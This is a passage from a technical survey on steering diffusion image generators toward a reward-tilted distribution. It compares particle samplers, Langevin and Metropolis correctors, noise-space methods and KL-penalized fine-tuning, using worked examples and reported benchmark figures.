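The advantage of steering over best-of-n is small and did not appear in a later comparison. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three random seeds and also tested a method that learns better proposals. This method runs four particles, computes how far their paths are from the target, and trains a small network to favor the paths with high weights. With so few particles, one path could dominate the training, so the method first flattens the weights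 enough to limit how far each update moves the sampler. It then runs four more particles with the improved proposals, for eight paths in total.

| Method | Paths | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
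| Learned proposals | 8 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

Best-of-n beat Feynman–Kac steering on all three measures at both budgets. Learned proposals gave the highest ImageReward, the score that Wang and colleagues optimized, but best-of-eight was better on the two measures that neither method used. The number of paths also does not include the time spent training the network.

Singhal and colleagues' results can be used to estimate roughly how close four particles come to the tilted distribution. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a reward spread of 0.5 and β = 0.1 give s/β = 5, for which importance resampling needs around 270,000 images. The normal formula gives an average reward of 2.9 for the exact tilt, which is above ImageReward's ceiling, so the true target must lie close to the best images the generator can produce. The four particles averaged 0.89, which the formula predicts for an exact tilt at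 β ≈ 0.5. In terms of reward, the run was about five times less selective than its nominal β of 0.1 implies.

At β = 1 the formula predicts an average of 0.62, and the four particles reached 0.58. But s/β is only 0.5 there, and picking by weight from four ordinary images would do about as well. By the same count, 16 ordinary images start to be enough for tilts up to s/β of about 2. For stronger tilts, a sampler with 4 to 16 particles needs value estimates much better than the plug-in estimate, at least at high noise. Without them, it mainly searches for a high-scoring image. Kalaivanan and colleagues note that practitioners often interpret resampling with few particles as a local form of best-of-n.

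## What do Langevin and Metropolis steps add?

A particle sampler corrects its errors by copying some images and deleting others, so it needs many images. Markov chain Monte Carlo can work with a single image, which it changes in small random steps. These steps are designed so that a long enough chain of them visits each region in proportion to its probability under the target. The starting point matters less as the chain gets longer.

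### Langevin steps

For a target density π, a Langevin step is

x' = x + (h/2) ∇ log π(x) + √h z,

where h is the step size and z is fresh standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the chain toward more probable images, and the noise keeps it from settling on the most probable one. The step needs only the score of π, so the normalizer Z plays no part.

The chain's long-run distribution approaches π only as the step size h goes to zero. If π is standard normal, each step multiplies x by 1 − h/2 and adds noise of variance h, so the chain settles at a variance of 1/(1 − h/4) instead of 1. That is 2.6 percent too large at h = 0.1 and 33 percent too large at h = 1, and running the chain longer does not reduce the error.

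### The Metropolis test

The Metropolis test removes the step-size error by treating each Langevin step as a proposal. The chain moves to x' with probability min(1, R), where

R = π(x') q(x | x') / (π(x) q(x' | x))

and q(x' | x) is the probability density of proposing x' from x. Otherwise it stays at x for another turn. Under this rule, a chain distributed as π moves from x to x' as often as it moves back, so its distribution remains π at any step size. Steps that are too large now cause rejections instead of bias.

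The normalizer cancels from R, but the test needs a ratio of densities. For the tilted distribution,

p*(x')/p*(x) = (p(x')/p(x)) exp((r(x') − r(x))/β).

The reward factor is easy to compute, even if the reward is a black box. The other factor is hard to compute because an ordinary diffusion model provides a score but not a density.

### Correctors between denoising steps

A Langevin chain run only on clean images would take far too long to turn noise into a plausible picture, so samplers combine the chain with denoising. A denoising step, called the predictor, takes the image to a lower noise level. The sampler then runs one or more Langevin steps, called the corrector, at that noise level before denoising again.

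With a reward, the correct distribution at noise level t is p_t exp(V_t/β), so the corrector needs the gradient of V_t. If it uses the plug-in estimate, it converges to the wrong distribution however many steps it takes. This error disappears at the end of sampling, where V_0 is the reward. In principle, a long enough chain at that last level would remove all the earlier errors, so the earlier distributions need not be exact as long as they leave the chain close to its final target.

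### Two prompts at once

Yang Song and colleagues introduced correctors in 2020 for ordinary diffusion sampling, and later work applied them to composed targets, which combine several distributions. For example, the normalized product of the distributions for two prompts, c_1 and c_2, favors images that fit both. This product is a reward tilt with p(x | c_1) as the base, log p(x | c_2) as the reward and β = 1. On clean images, its score is the sum of the two prompts' scores. Du, Durkan and colleagues point out in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023) that this sum is not the right score on noisy images, because noising a product gives a different distribution from multiplying two noised distributions.

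Suppose the two prompts give normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, and a_t² + σ_t² = 1. The product of their densities is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. After noising, its score is −x/(1 − a_t²/2), which goes from −x at pure noise to −2x at the end. The two prompts' scores sum to −2x at every noise level, which pulls samples toward 0 too strongly until the end. A stochastic sampler using this sum ends with a variance of 1/3. A deterministic sampler ends with almost no variance, so nearly every starting noise gives the same result. A Langevin chain with the same summed score settles at the correct variance of 1/2, apart from its step-size error.

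Du and colleagues tested correctors on two image tasks. In the first, they trained a model on pictures of blocks, giving it the position of only one object per picture, then composed the model with itself to place five. In the second, they steered an unconditional ImageNet model toward a requested class with a classifier. They also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the image a random momentum and follows the gradient for several steps per proposal.

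| Sampler | All five blocks in place | Requested ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 51.0% | 18.6% |
| Langevin corrector | 54.8% | 66.3% |
| Langevin with Metropolis test | 63.9% | 83.7% |
| Hamiltonian, no test | 68.1% | 90.8% |
| Hamiltonian with Metropolis test | 72.7% | 94.6% |

In a two-dimensional test, spending the same computation on extra denoising steps helped much less than a corrector did.

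To run the Metropolis test, Du and colleagues trained networks that output a single number, the unnormalized log-density, and took its gradient as the score. The extra backward pass doubles memory and compute, and sampling with the more sophisticated chains can take five times as long as ordinary diffusion sampling. The percentages measure whether images meet the conditions, not whether they follow the product distribution. The method also failed to sample the product of two distributions that did not overlap.

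### Classifier-free guidance as a corrector

Classifier-free guidance already includes a Langevin step, according to Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. Write s_c and s for the scores with and without the prompt, so that the guided score is s_c + w(s_c − s). A stochastic sampler applies all of this score, while a deterministic denoising step for the prompted model applies half of s_c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

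½ [s_c + 2w(s_c − s)],

which, with the sampler's fresh noise, is a Langevin step. In the limit of small steps, then, guidance alternates between ordinary denoising for the prompt and one corrector step with guidance strength 2w. A single step moves the image only part of the way toward that sharper distribution.

To measure how far guidance misses its intended target, the distribution proportional to p(x | c)^(1+w) p(x)^(−w), Bradley and Nakkiran solved a case in which p(x | c) is normal with variance 1 and p(x) is normal with variance 2, both with mean 0. These are the variances of the samples:

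| Guidance strength w | Intended target | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The last row corresponds to a common default setting for the generator SDXL. The stochastic and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution only without guidance, so switching samplers in a guided generator can change the base distribution that a reward tilts. The predictor-corrector equivalence covers only the stochastic sampler, although the deterministic one is more common. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two seem to behave similarly in practice and leave the reason as an open question.

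### Weights in place of chains

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the summed or guided score and correct the result with weights. The weights account for the difference between how the sampler changes the density of its images and how the intended sequence of distributions changes. For a product of two models, a particle's log-weight grows at the rate g_t² s_1·s_2, where s_1 and s_2 are the two scores and g_t² is the noise variance added per unit of time. In the two-prompt example, s_1·s_2 = x² − a_t², so particles far from zero gain weight. If the particles start with variance 1/2, the weights exactly offset the excess pull toward zero and keep the weighted variance at 1/2.

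For classifier-free guidance, the rate is ½ g_t² w(1+w) ‖s_c − s‖². The sampler has already computed both scores, so the weights need no extra network calls. However, the method needs many particles and resamples them as other particle samplers do.

Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend the weights to targets defined by almost any function of several models' densities, with an optional reward tilt. A target can favor images that have high density under one model and low density under another. The weights require the densities themselves, so the method tracks each particle's log-density under every model. Updating these log-densities requires the divergence of each model's velocity, which the method has to estimate with random vectors when the data have many dimensions.

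With two overlapping normal distributions and 100,000 particles per model, the samples closely matched the exact target. In the image test, one model was trained on handwritten 1s and 6s and the other on 1s and 7s, and the target favored the digit that was in only one model's training data. Mattar and Freedman judged these samples by eye and had to clip the log-densities to prevent numerical overflow.

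### A Metropolis test from scores alone

A score is the slope of a log-density, so adding it up along a line gives the change in log-density between the ends:

log p_t(x') − log p_t(x) = ∫ s(x + u(x' − x), t)·(x' − x) du, with u from 0 to 1.

*Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (Lam, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to run a Metropolis test on an ordinary pretrained model. The practical version approximates the integral with Simpson's rule, which averages the scores at the start, midpoint and end with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. This version needs one more network call per proposal than a plain Langevin step. An exact version accepts with the correct probability without computing the integral, but it takes a random number of network calls and assumes a perfect score.

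They measured image quality by Fréchet distance to real images, where lower is better, using one corrector step per denoising step.

| Sampler | ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | Faces (FFHQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 2.32 | 2.47 |
| Denoising only, equal network calls | 2.32 | 2.45 |
| With Langevin steps | 3.64 | 2.94 |
| With Metropolis-tested steps | 2.15 | 2.43 |

Langevin steps made the images worse without the Metropolis test and slightly better with it. None of these models took text prompts, and the experiments didn't use a reward.

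*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a strong tilt. It steers a climate emulator toward hot and dry extremes in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. The sampler carries weighted particles and, after each resampling, moves the copies apart with Metropolis-tested steps. For events with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, it estimated the probability 9 to 1,413 times faster than independent sampling. Conditioning on a one-in-100,000 event moves the distribution 11.5 nats from the base, about as far as a tilt with s/β of nearly 5 does when rewards are normally distributed.

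The probability estimate is unbiased even with poor guidance, provided that the Metropolis steps leave each intermediate distribution unchanged. With Simpson's rule, they do so only approximately. The reward is also simpler than a human-preference score because it comes from a threshold on a known quantity, for which Subedi and colleagues could derive approximate guidance in closed form.

### Distant modes and imperfect scores

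Even a chain with the right long-run distribution can take impractically long to reach it. For two equal clusters at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, the density halfway between them is about 1/130,000 of its peak, so a chain with small steps almost never crosses. The Metropolis test does not help, because it rejects most proposals that land in the gap. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 merges the clusters into a single hump, where the chain can move freely.

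In reward tilting, a corrector can shift probability between compositions only at high noise, where estimates of V_t are least accurate. By the time these estimates are accurate, the layout is fixed, and further steps only vary the details. A chain stuck in one cluster may appear to have converged.

Errors in the learned score are another obstacle. Near one of two well-separated modes, the score hardly depends on how much probability the other has. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) shows that some methods' learned scores misrepresent the relative weights of isolated modes. Its Metropolis test removes this error, but it rejects more proposals when the score is worse. However, the paper's method samples Bayesian posteriors, whose densities are known up to a constant.

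On an image generator, a Metropolis test built from the network's own scores can correct error from the step size but not errors in the scores. The chain then targets the distribution that the scores imply, which may differ from the base distribution of images the generator normally produces. The network's output might not be the gradient of any log-density. In that case, the integral of the scores from the current image to the proposed one depends on the path, and the test has no well-defined target.

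Compute also limits the length of the chain. Ten Langevin steps at each level of a 40-step sampler bring the total to 440 network calls, and testing each step with Simpson's rule brings it to about 840. Lam and colleagues prove that their exact sampler needs only slightly more calls as the required accuracy increases. But the proof covers only smooth distributions with a single peak, and the bound grows roughly as d^1.5, where d is the number of values in an image, so doubling an image's width and height multiplies the bound by eight.

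### Tests on large text-to-image models

Du and colleagues used the 64×64-pixel base model of Imagen, Google's text-to-image system, to build large images from overlapping tiles, each with its own prompt. They ran two Langevin steps after most of the 256 denoising steps and showed a few examples. Bradley and Nakkiran tested their theory by running Langevin correctors on SDXL. More Langevin steps tended to improve image quality but also made the guidance look stronger, which suggests that one step per noise level leaves the chain far from its target distribution.

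Skreta and colleagues tested SDXL on eight prompts that each asked for two objects in different colors. On GenEval, an object-checking benchmark, ordinary guidance scored 0.16 and weighted particles scored 0.27. But each weighted image came from a batch of 64 particles, while each baseline image came from a single run, and they did not compare the weighted images with the best of 64 baseline runs. The weights varied so much that the images within a batch were nearly identical. Dividing the weights by a constant and resampling during only part of the run gave about 16 distinct images from 1,024 particles and a score of 0.28, but those changes alter the target distribution.

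None of these experiments involved sampling with a learned reward or checking the images against a known distribution. A Metropolis test for a reward tilt would be simpler to apply to the starting noise of a deterministic sampler, because that noise has a known Gaussian density.

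## Can the reward tilt be applied to the starting noise?

With a deterministic sampler, the finished image is a function g(z) of the starting noise z, which is standard Gaussian. Instead of changing how the sampler denoises, one can change how often it starts from each noise. Write N(z) for the Gaussian density. The tilted noise density weights each noise by the reward of the image it leads to:

q*(z) = N(z) exp(r(g(z))/β) / Z.

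If the unchanged sampler starts from noise drawn from q*, its images follow the tilted distribution p* exactly.

### The proof and the KL cost

Let f be any bounded function of an image, such as one that equals 1 if the image contains a red car and 0 otherwise. Then

E_q*[f(g(z))] = (1/Z) E_N[f(g(z)) exp(r(g(z))/β)]
= (1/Z) E_p[f(x) exp(r(x)/β)]
= E_p*[f(x)].

The second line holds because g maps Gaussian noise to images distributed as p. Setting f = 1 shows that Z is the same number in both spaces. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* makes this argument. It doesn't require g to be invertible or smooth, as *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it also covers one-step generators. It covers stochastic samplers too if z includes all the noise they add during sampling.

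Tilting the noise also gives the same KL divergence from the base as tilting the images. For x = g(z), the ratios q*(z)/N(z) and p*(x)/p(x) both equal exp(r(x)/β)/Z, and averaging their logarithms gives KL(q*, N) = KL(p*, p). For any other noise distribution q, KL(q, N) is at least as large as the divergence between the resulting image distribution and the base, so penalizing it also limits how far the images move. KL(q, N) can be larger because q may change the relative probabilities of noises that give the same image. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) proves that q* is the closest to the Gaussian of all noise distributions that produce p*.

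In the earlier three-image example, suppose z is a single number and the sampler returns image A when z is below 0.52, image B when z is from 0.52 to 1.64, and image C when z is above 1.64. At β = 0.25, q* puts 91 percent of its probability above 1.64. Within each range, its density keeps its Gaussian shape.

### What becomes easier and what stays hard

The base density is now known exactly. Errors in the network no longer matter for the theory, because p is defined as whatever g produces. This definition also covers the effect of classifier-free guidance, which breaks the formulas for noisy images. The value of a starting noise is r(g(z)), with no average over completions. Because the generator stays frozen, every result is an image it could already have made.

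The reward landscape can also be smoother in noise space. In the earlier example of clusters at −5 and 5, a chain of small steps between samples almost never crosses the gap. A deterministic sampler sends negative noise to the left cluster and positive noise to the right one. These two noise regions meet at zero, where the Gaussian density is highest, so a chain of small steps in the noise can cross between them more easily.

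However, Stable Diffusion 3 starts from 65,536 random numbers at 512 × 512 pixels, and Venkatraman and colleagues note that the tilted noise density can still have many separate peaks. Rejection sampling needs as many attempts as before, because Z and the distribution of rewards are unchanged. The hardness results also still hold. If g returns the sign of each coordinate, it turns Gaussian noise into the uniform sign vectors of the PARTITION example, so sampling from q* would solve PARTITION.

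### Random search and gradient ascent

The simplest method draws several starting noises, generates an image from each and keeps one. If it picks the image with probability proportional to exp(r/β), the distribution of the kept image converges to p* as the number of draws grows. Best-of-n, which keeps the image with the highest reward, has no fixed target. Local search instead improves a single noise. For example, ZeNO, a gradient-free method from 2026, adds small random perturbations to the current noise, scores the resulting images and moves the noise toward the perturbations with above-average rewards.

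If the reward and the generator are differentiable, backpropagation gives the direction in which to move the noise. DOODL (2023), direct noise optimization (2024) and ReNO (2024) all use this method. Eyring and colleagues write their common goal as maximizing the reward r(g(z)) minus a penalty that keeps the noise z plausible as a Gaussian sample. ReNO applies the method to few-step generators, which are trained to imitate a slower diffusion model and need only one to four network calls per image.

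The penalty is necessary because the network was trained only on typical noise. In d dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to √d, which is 128 for the generator SD-Turbo. But ascent with the penalty still does not sample from q*. Suppose r(g(z)) = v·z for a vector v of length 1, and β = 1. The exact q* is then a Gaussian shifted by v. The coordinate along v rises by 1 on average, and the other 16,383 coordinates keep their original distribution. Ascent on log q*, whose penalty is ‖z‖²/2, takes every starting noise to the single point v, which has length 1 instead of 128. Ascent that holds the length at 128 takes almost every starting noise to 128v. Both lose all variety, and the second also raises the average reward 128 times as much as the tilt does.

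Stopping the ascent early preserves some variety, but the resulting distribution depends on the number and size of the steps and generally doesn't match any reward tilt. Adding fresh noise of the right size to each step of ascent on log q* gives a Langevin chain, which samples from q* as the steps shrink.

Simple selection can do as well as more elaborate search. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* reports tests on SD-Turbo, where the base model had an aesthetic score of 6.09. Choosing the best of 32 images raised the score to 6.57 in 2.5 seconds, while ReNO reached 6.52 in 2.4 seconds and ZeNO reached 6.50 in 31 seconds.

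### Markov chains on the noise

For a Metropolis test on the noise, one convenient proposal is

z' = √(1 − h²) z + hδ,

where δ is fresh Gaussian noise and h sets the step size. If z is Gaussian, this proposal is as likely to go from one noise to another as to go back, so the Gaussian densities cancel from the test. The chain accepts z' with probability min(1, exp((r(g(z')) − r(g(z)))/β)). It needs no gradients and converges to q* at any h, but every proposal requires generating a whole image.

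Convergence can be slow. Venkatraman and colleagues steered the face generator StyleGAN3, which has only 512 noise coordinates, toward text captions with ImageReward as the reward. The average reward was −1.52 without steering and −0.62 with a Hamiltonian chain. A learned sampler with the same target reached 1.23, so at least one of the two methods was far from that target. The team observed that the chain could get stuck in low-reward modes. The chain performed consistently badly on a different face generator with more noise coordinates, which they attributed to the dimension and to high barriers between good regions.

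They did not run the Hamiltonian chain on Stable Diffusion 3 because it would have to backpropagate through the reward model, the decoder and every sampling step. For protein structures, they used a gradient-free random walk, which avoids this backpropagation. It raised the average log-reward from −1.33 to −0.64, while the learned sampler reached 0.42.

### Noise Hypernetworks

Search and chains start over for each image. Several methods instead train a network once to turn Gaussian noise into better noise, and leave the generator frozen. Eyring and colleagues train a network f that adds a correction to z, with the loss

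L(f) = E[½‖f(z)‖² − r(g(z + f(z)))/β].

The first term stands in for the KL divergence. If z + f(z) is an invertible function of z, the exact divergence is

E[½‖f(z)‖² + tr J − log |det(I + J)|],

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The two terms that the loss drops account for how the correction stretches or squeezes the noise. If f never changes faster than L times its input, with L below 1, the error is at most d(−log(1 − L) − L) nats. For the generator SANA-Sprint, which has 32,768 noise coordinates, this bound is 1.6 nats at L = 0.01 but 176 at L = 0.1. Training starts from f = 0 and penalizes large corrections, but nothing enforces a limit on L.

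Dropping these terms also changes the target, because the loss then treats each noise sample separately. Its minimizer sends z to the u that maximizes r(g(u)) − (β/2)‖u − z‖², which is the transport solution from the discussion of tractability, applied to noise with κ = β/2. For a linear reward, this agrees with the tilt, since both shift the Gaussian by v/β. For r(g(z)) = −(z − b)² with β = 1, both move the mean two-thirds of the way to b, but the minimizer keeps only a ninth of the variance, compared with a third under the exact tilt. Even a perfectly trained hypernetwork can therefore produce too little variety.

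Even with the exact KL term, a correction with L < 1 can only deform the Gaussian smoothly. It can thin out the region between clusters of noise, but it cannot separate the clusters completely.

In practice, f is the generator itself with a small set of added weights, so one correction takes about as long as one generation step. The reward is a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and a CLIP score, and training requires its gradient. Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with β = 1 and tested on GenEval, which was not part of the reward. The methods in the best-of-50 and ReNO rows use the same rewards at generation time.

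| GenEval score (seconds per image) | SD-Turbo | SANA-Sprint | FLUX-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.49 (0.2) | 0.70 (0.2) | 0.68 (0.7) |
| Noise Hypernetwork | 0.57 (0.3) | 0.75 (0.3) | 0.72 (0.9) |
| Best of 50 | 0.60 (10) | 0.79 (15) | not reported |
| ReNO | 0.63 (20) | 0.81 (30) | 0.76 (40) |

The hypernetwork achieves roughly half of ReNO's gain in about a hundredth of the time. Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint's weights on the same rewards lowered its score to 0.67 and introduced visible artifacts. This comparison favors the noise method both because the generator stayed frozen and because only the hypernetwork had a KL penalty. The penalty in image space is intractable for a one-step generator.

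### Outsourced diffusion sampling

Venkatraman and colleagues train a second diffusion model whose outputs are starting noises for the first. Let τ be one path of this second model, ending at z. The loss for the path is

(log Z_φ + log p_φ(τ) − log N(z) − r(g(z))/β − log p_B(τ | z))².

Here p_φ(τ) is the probability of the path under the trained model, and p_B(τ | z) is the probability that a fixed noising process starting at z would retrace it. The number Z_φ is a learned estimate of Z. The loss is zero when both descriptions give the path the same probability. If the loss is zero on every path and the steps are small enough, the second model samples from q*.

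The exact solution of this loss is the tilted noise density, with no approximate KL term. The loss uses only the value of the reward, and the model can train on any path, including stored ones, which helps it find separate modes. A diffusion model can also represent a noise distribution with several modes.

How well this works in practice depends on how close training gets to zero loss. One test on small images steered an unconditional CIFAR-10 generator toward a class. Samples from the learned noise had a Fréchet distance of 34 to real images of the class, compared with 47 for a Hamiltonian chain and 85 without steering. Fine-tuning with Adjoint Matching reached 19. All three steering methods had the same target, so the differences between them reflect errors in reaching it.

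On Stable Diffusion 3 with ImageReward, the average reward over four prompts rose from 0.79 to 1.27. Adjusting the strength of classifier-free guidance for each prompt gave an average of only 0.84.

### Noise Policy Optimization

*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* introduces Noise Policy Optimization, which trains a small flow model over the noise. The flow starts from Gaussian noise and takes ten steps to produce z, from which the frozen generator makes an image. Training adds noise to z, giving z_t, and uses the loss

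E[A ρ w(t) ‖v(z_t, t) − u_t‖² + λ‖v(z_t, t) − v_ref(z_t, t)‖²].

Here v is the flow's velocity and u_t is the velocity that would lead back to z. A is the reward of the image minus the average reward of its group, and w(t) is a weight. The update makes z more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. The factor ρ estimates how much more probable z is under the current flow than under the older one that generated it, and is held constant when computing the gradient. The second term pulls the flow toward v_ref, a flow that maps Gaussian noise to Gaussian noise.

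A flow of this kind can transform the Gaussian into a distribution with several nearly separate peaks. The method learns faster because it needs neither reward gradients nor the probabilities of whole sampling paths. With one-step SANA-Sprint, it raised the aesthetic score from 6.29 to 6.55, compared with 6.38 for outsourced diffusion sampling.

The derivation starts from the exact KL objective, but the loss only approximates it. The penalty approximates the KL divergence with its time-dependent weights set to 1, and ρ is a heuristic estimate. The developers chose λ separately for each experiment, looking for a high and steadily rising reward. The trained noise distribution therefore has no known β.

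### LeNO

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, also learn a correction to each noise, but they make it random and preserve the noise's length:

a = ημ(z) + σε, z' = ‖z‖ (z + a)/‖z + a‖.

The network μ predicts a direction, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and η and σ are fixed at 0.3 and 0.2. For each z, training tries 32 corrections, scores the images, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation to get advantages A_i. The objective to maximize is

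E[average of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i) A_i) − λ(η²/(2σ²))‖μ(z)‖²],

where ρ_i is the probability of correction i under the current network divided by its probability under the previous one, and clipping keeps ρ_i between 0.8 and 1.2. Only reward values are necessary.

Without λ, the penalty is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the Gaussian. If μ is zero, the correction rotates z in a random direction without changing its length, so Gaussian noise stays Gaussian. A nonzero μ shifts the distribution of a, which adds a divergence of η²‖μ(z)‖²/(2σ²) for each z. Computing z' from z and a cannot increase the divergence. Unlike the approximation in Noise Hypernetworks, this proof does not require the correction to be invertible or its slope to be limited.

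However, the bound can be very loose. If μ were the same for every z, the corrected noise would be close to a shifted Gaussian, and the bound would be about 26 times the true divergence. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward, so doubling all rewards leaves training essentially unchanged, whereas it would make the exact tilt twice as strong. LeNO therefore does not target p* at any fixed β either. It can only change the direction of the noise locally around each z, since the distribution of lengths stays the same.

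The correction has to depend on the starting noise z. When the network received the same dummy noise every time, the reward soon stopped improving, because no single shift works for every starting noise unless the reward is nearly linear.

On the one-step generator SDXL-Turbo, separately trained networks beat Noise Hypernetworks on all three rewards tested. For example, they raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02, while Noise Hypernetworks reached 0.94. Searching with 800 generator calls per image reached 1.20 with best-of-n and 1.26 with ZeNO. Taking the best of 50 LeNO images reached 1.44 with only 100 calls, although this makes the method a search for a high score again.

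### Reported diversity

The results for all four methods include how much the images for one prompt vary across seeds. LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between images, and the DINO and CLIP distances measure differences in content using learned features. Higher values mean more variety.

| Method and generator | Training reward | Change in score | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Hypernetwork, SANA-Sprint | Four preference scores | GenEval 0.70 to 0.75 | LPIPS 0.608 to 0.592, DINO 0.220 to 0.175 |
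| Outsourced diffusion sampling, Stable Diffusion 3 | ImageReward | 0.79 to 1.27 | CLIP 0.19 to 0.16 |
| Noise Policy Optimization, SANA-Sprint (four steps) | Aesthetic score | 6.18 to 6.54 | LPIPS 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Noise Policy Optimization, SANA-Sprint (four steps) | JPEG compressibility | −0.515 to −0.185 | LPIPS 0.64 to 0.32 |
| LeNO, SDXL-Turbo | ImageReward | 0.97 to 1.20 | LPIPS 0.598 to 0.628, DINO 0.195 to 0.206 |

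Eyring and colleagues say the hypernetwork's diversity is in the same range as the base model's. That fits the LPIPS figures, but the DINO distance fell by a fifth, so the images lost more variety in content than in visual detail.

LeNO's corrections for PickScore and the aesthetic score also kept at least 99 percent of the base's diversity, but Kim and colleagues measured this after 800 training steps, when the reward gains were modest. If ImageReward varies by about 0.5 across seeds, as it seems to on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an exact tilt that raises it by 0.23 is only a tenth of a nat from the base and should barely reduce diversity.

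The compressibility result shows that a frozen generator does not guarantee variety. The reward favors small files, and so plain images, which tend to look alike, so some of the loss of variety would occur even under an exact tilt. ImageReward, which was not part of training, fell from 0.98 to 0.32, so the images also followed their prompts less well. Flow-GRPO, which changes the generator's weights, raised the same compressibility reward further, to −0.111, with an LPIPS diversity of 0.11 and an ImageReward of −2.00. Because the two methods stopped at different rewards and neither has a known β, the comparison cannot separate the benefit of working in noise space from the effect of a weaker tilt.

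## Does fine-tuning with a KL penalty reach the target?

Unlike noise-space methods, which leave the generator frozen, fine-tuning changes its weights, often by maximizing reward minus a KL penalty. The objective J has p* as its only maximizer, but its penalty is the divergence between two distributions of finished images, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. Training therefore uses a different penalty, and the resulting objective can have a different optimum.

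### Denoising as a decision process

DDPO and DPOK, two methods from 2023, applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models by treating denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the noisy image x_t, its noise level and the prompt. The action is the next, less noisy image x_s, and the policy is the sampler's step distribution p_θ(x_s | x_t). Only the last step receives a reward, r(x_0).

The probability of a finished image is an integral over all the paths that could produce it. A single stochastic step, by contrast, is Gaussian with a known mean, so its log-probability is easy to compute. The gradient of the average reward is

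E[r(x_0) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_s | x_t)],

which makes the steps of high-reward paths more likely and needs no reward gradient.

DDPO maximized the reward alone, and DPOK added a KL penalty. Flow-matching models usually sample deterministically, which leaves no step probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (both 2025) therefore train with a stochastic sampler that has the same distribution at each noise level as the deterministic one. They generate a group of images per prompt, subtract the group's mean reward from each image's reward, divide by the group's standard deviation, and use the result in place of r(x_0).

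### The penalty covers the whole path

The KL penalty in these methods compares the trained model with the base model one step at a time. If a base step and a trained step have means μ and μ_θ and the same noise variance v, the KL divergence between them is ‖μ_θ − μ‖²/(2v). Summing this over the steps and averaging over the trained model's own paths gives the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of whole paths. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) calls this the standard approach for flow models, because these models' estimates of image densities are unreliable.

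Write τ for a path from x_T to x_0, and q for the trained model's distribution of finished images. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

KL(p_θ(τ), p(τ)) = KL(q, p) + E_q[KL(p_θ(τ | x_0), p(τ | x_0))].

The last term penalizes reaching the same images by different paths, so the path penalty is never smaller than the image penalty in J.

### The initial-value bias

Suppose first that training could also change the distribution of the starting noise. By the same argument as for J, the best path distribution would be p(τ) exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z. Its images follow p*, and the routes to each image stay as they were, so the extra charge is zero. Its starting noise has density N(x_T) exp(V_T(x_T)/β)/Z, where N is the Gaussian density and

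V_T(x_T) = β log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_T].

The average here is over the images that the base sampler makes from x_T, and in most practical samplers the starting noise affects those images. Earlier, V_T was constant because the average was over the noising posterior, in which pure noise carries no information about the image.

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps drawing x_T from the Gaussian, so the best it can do is tilt the paths from each x_T separately:

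p_opt(τ) = p(τ) exp((r(x_0) − V_T(x_T))/β).

Integrating over all paths that end at x_0 gives

p_opt(x_0) = p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) E[exp(−V_T(x_T)/β) | x_0].

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) describes the last factor, the initial-value bias. Training cannot use promising starting noises more often, so the bias lowers the probability of images that come mostly from them.

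Suppose there are only two starting noises, seed 1 and seed 2, each used half the time. The images have reward 2 or 0, and the base produces both equally often overall. The exact target gives the better image a probability of 88 percent at β = 1 and 99.97 percent at β = 0.25. The optimum under the path penalty depends on how the seeds divide the images between them:

| Chance of the better image in the base, from seed 1 and seed 2 | Its share at the optimum, β = 1 | Its share at the optimum, β = 0.25 |
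|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 95% and 5% | 64% | 99.7% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row at β = 1, the trained model makes the better image 99 percent of the time from seed 1 and 28 percent of the time from seed 2. Under the exact target, 84 percent of samples would start from seed 1. In the last row, each seed determines its image. The base model has no path from seed 2 to the better image, so adding one would make the KL infinite, and the optimum is the unchanged base model at every temperature. In a deterministic sampler, every seed determines its image, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning such a sampler with the path penalty has no effect.

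### Learning the starting noise

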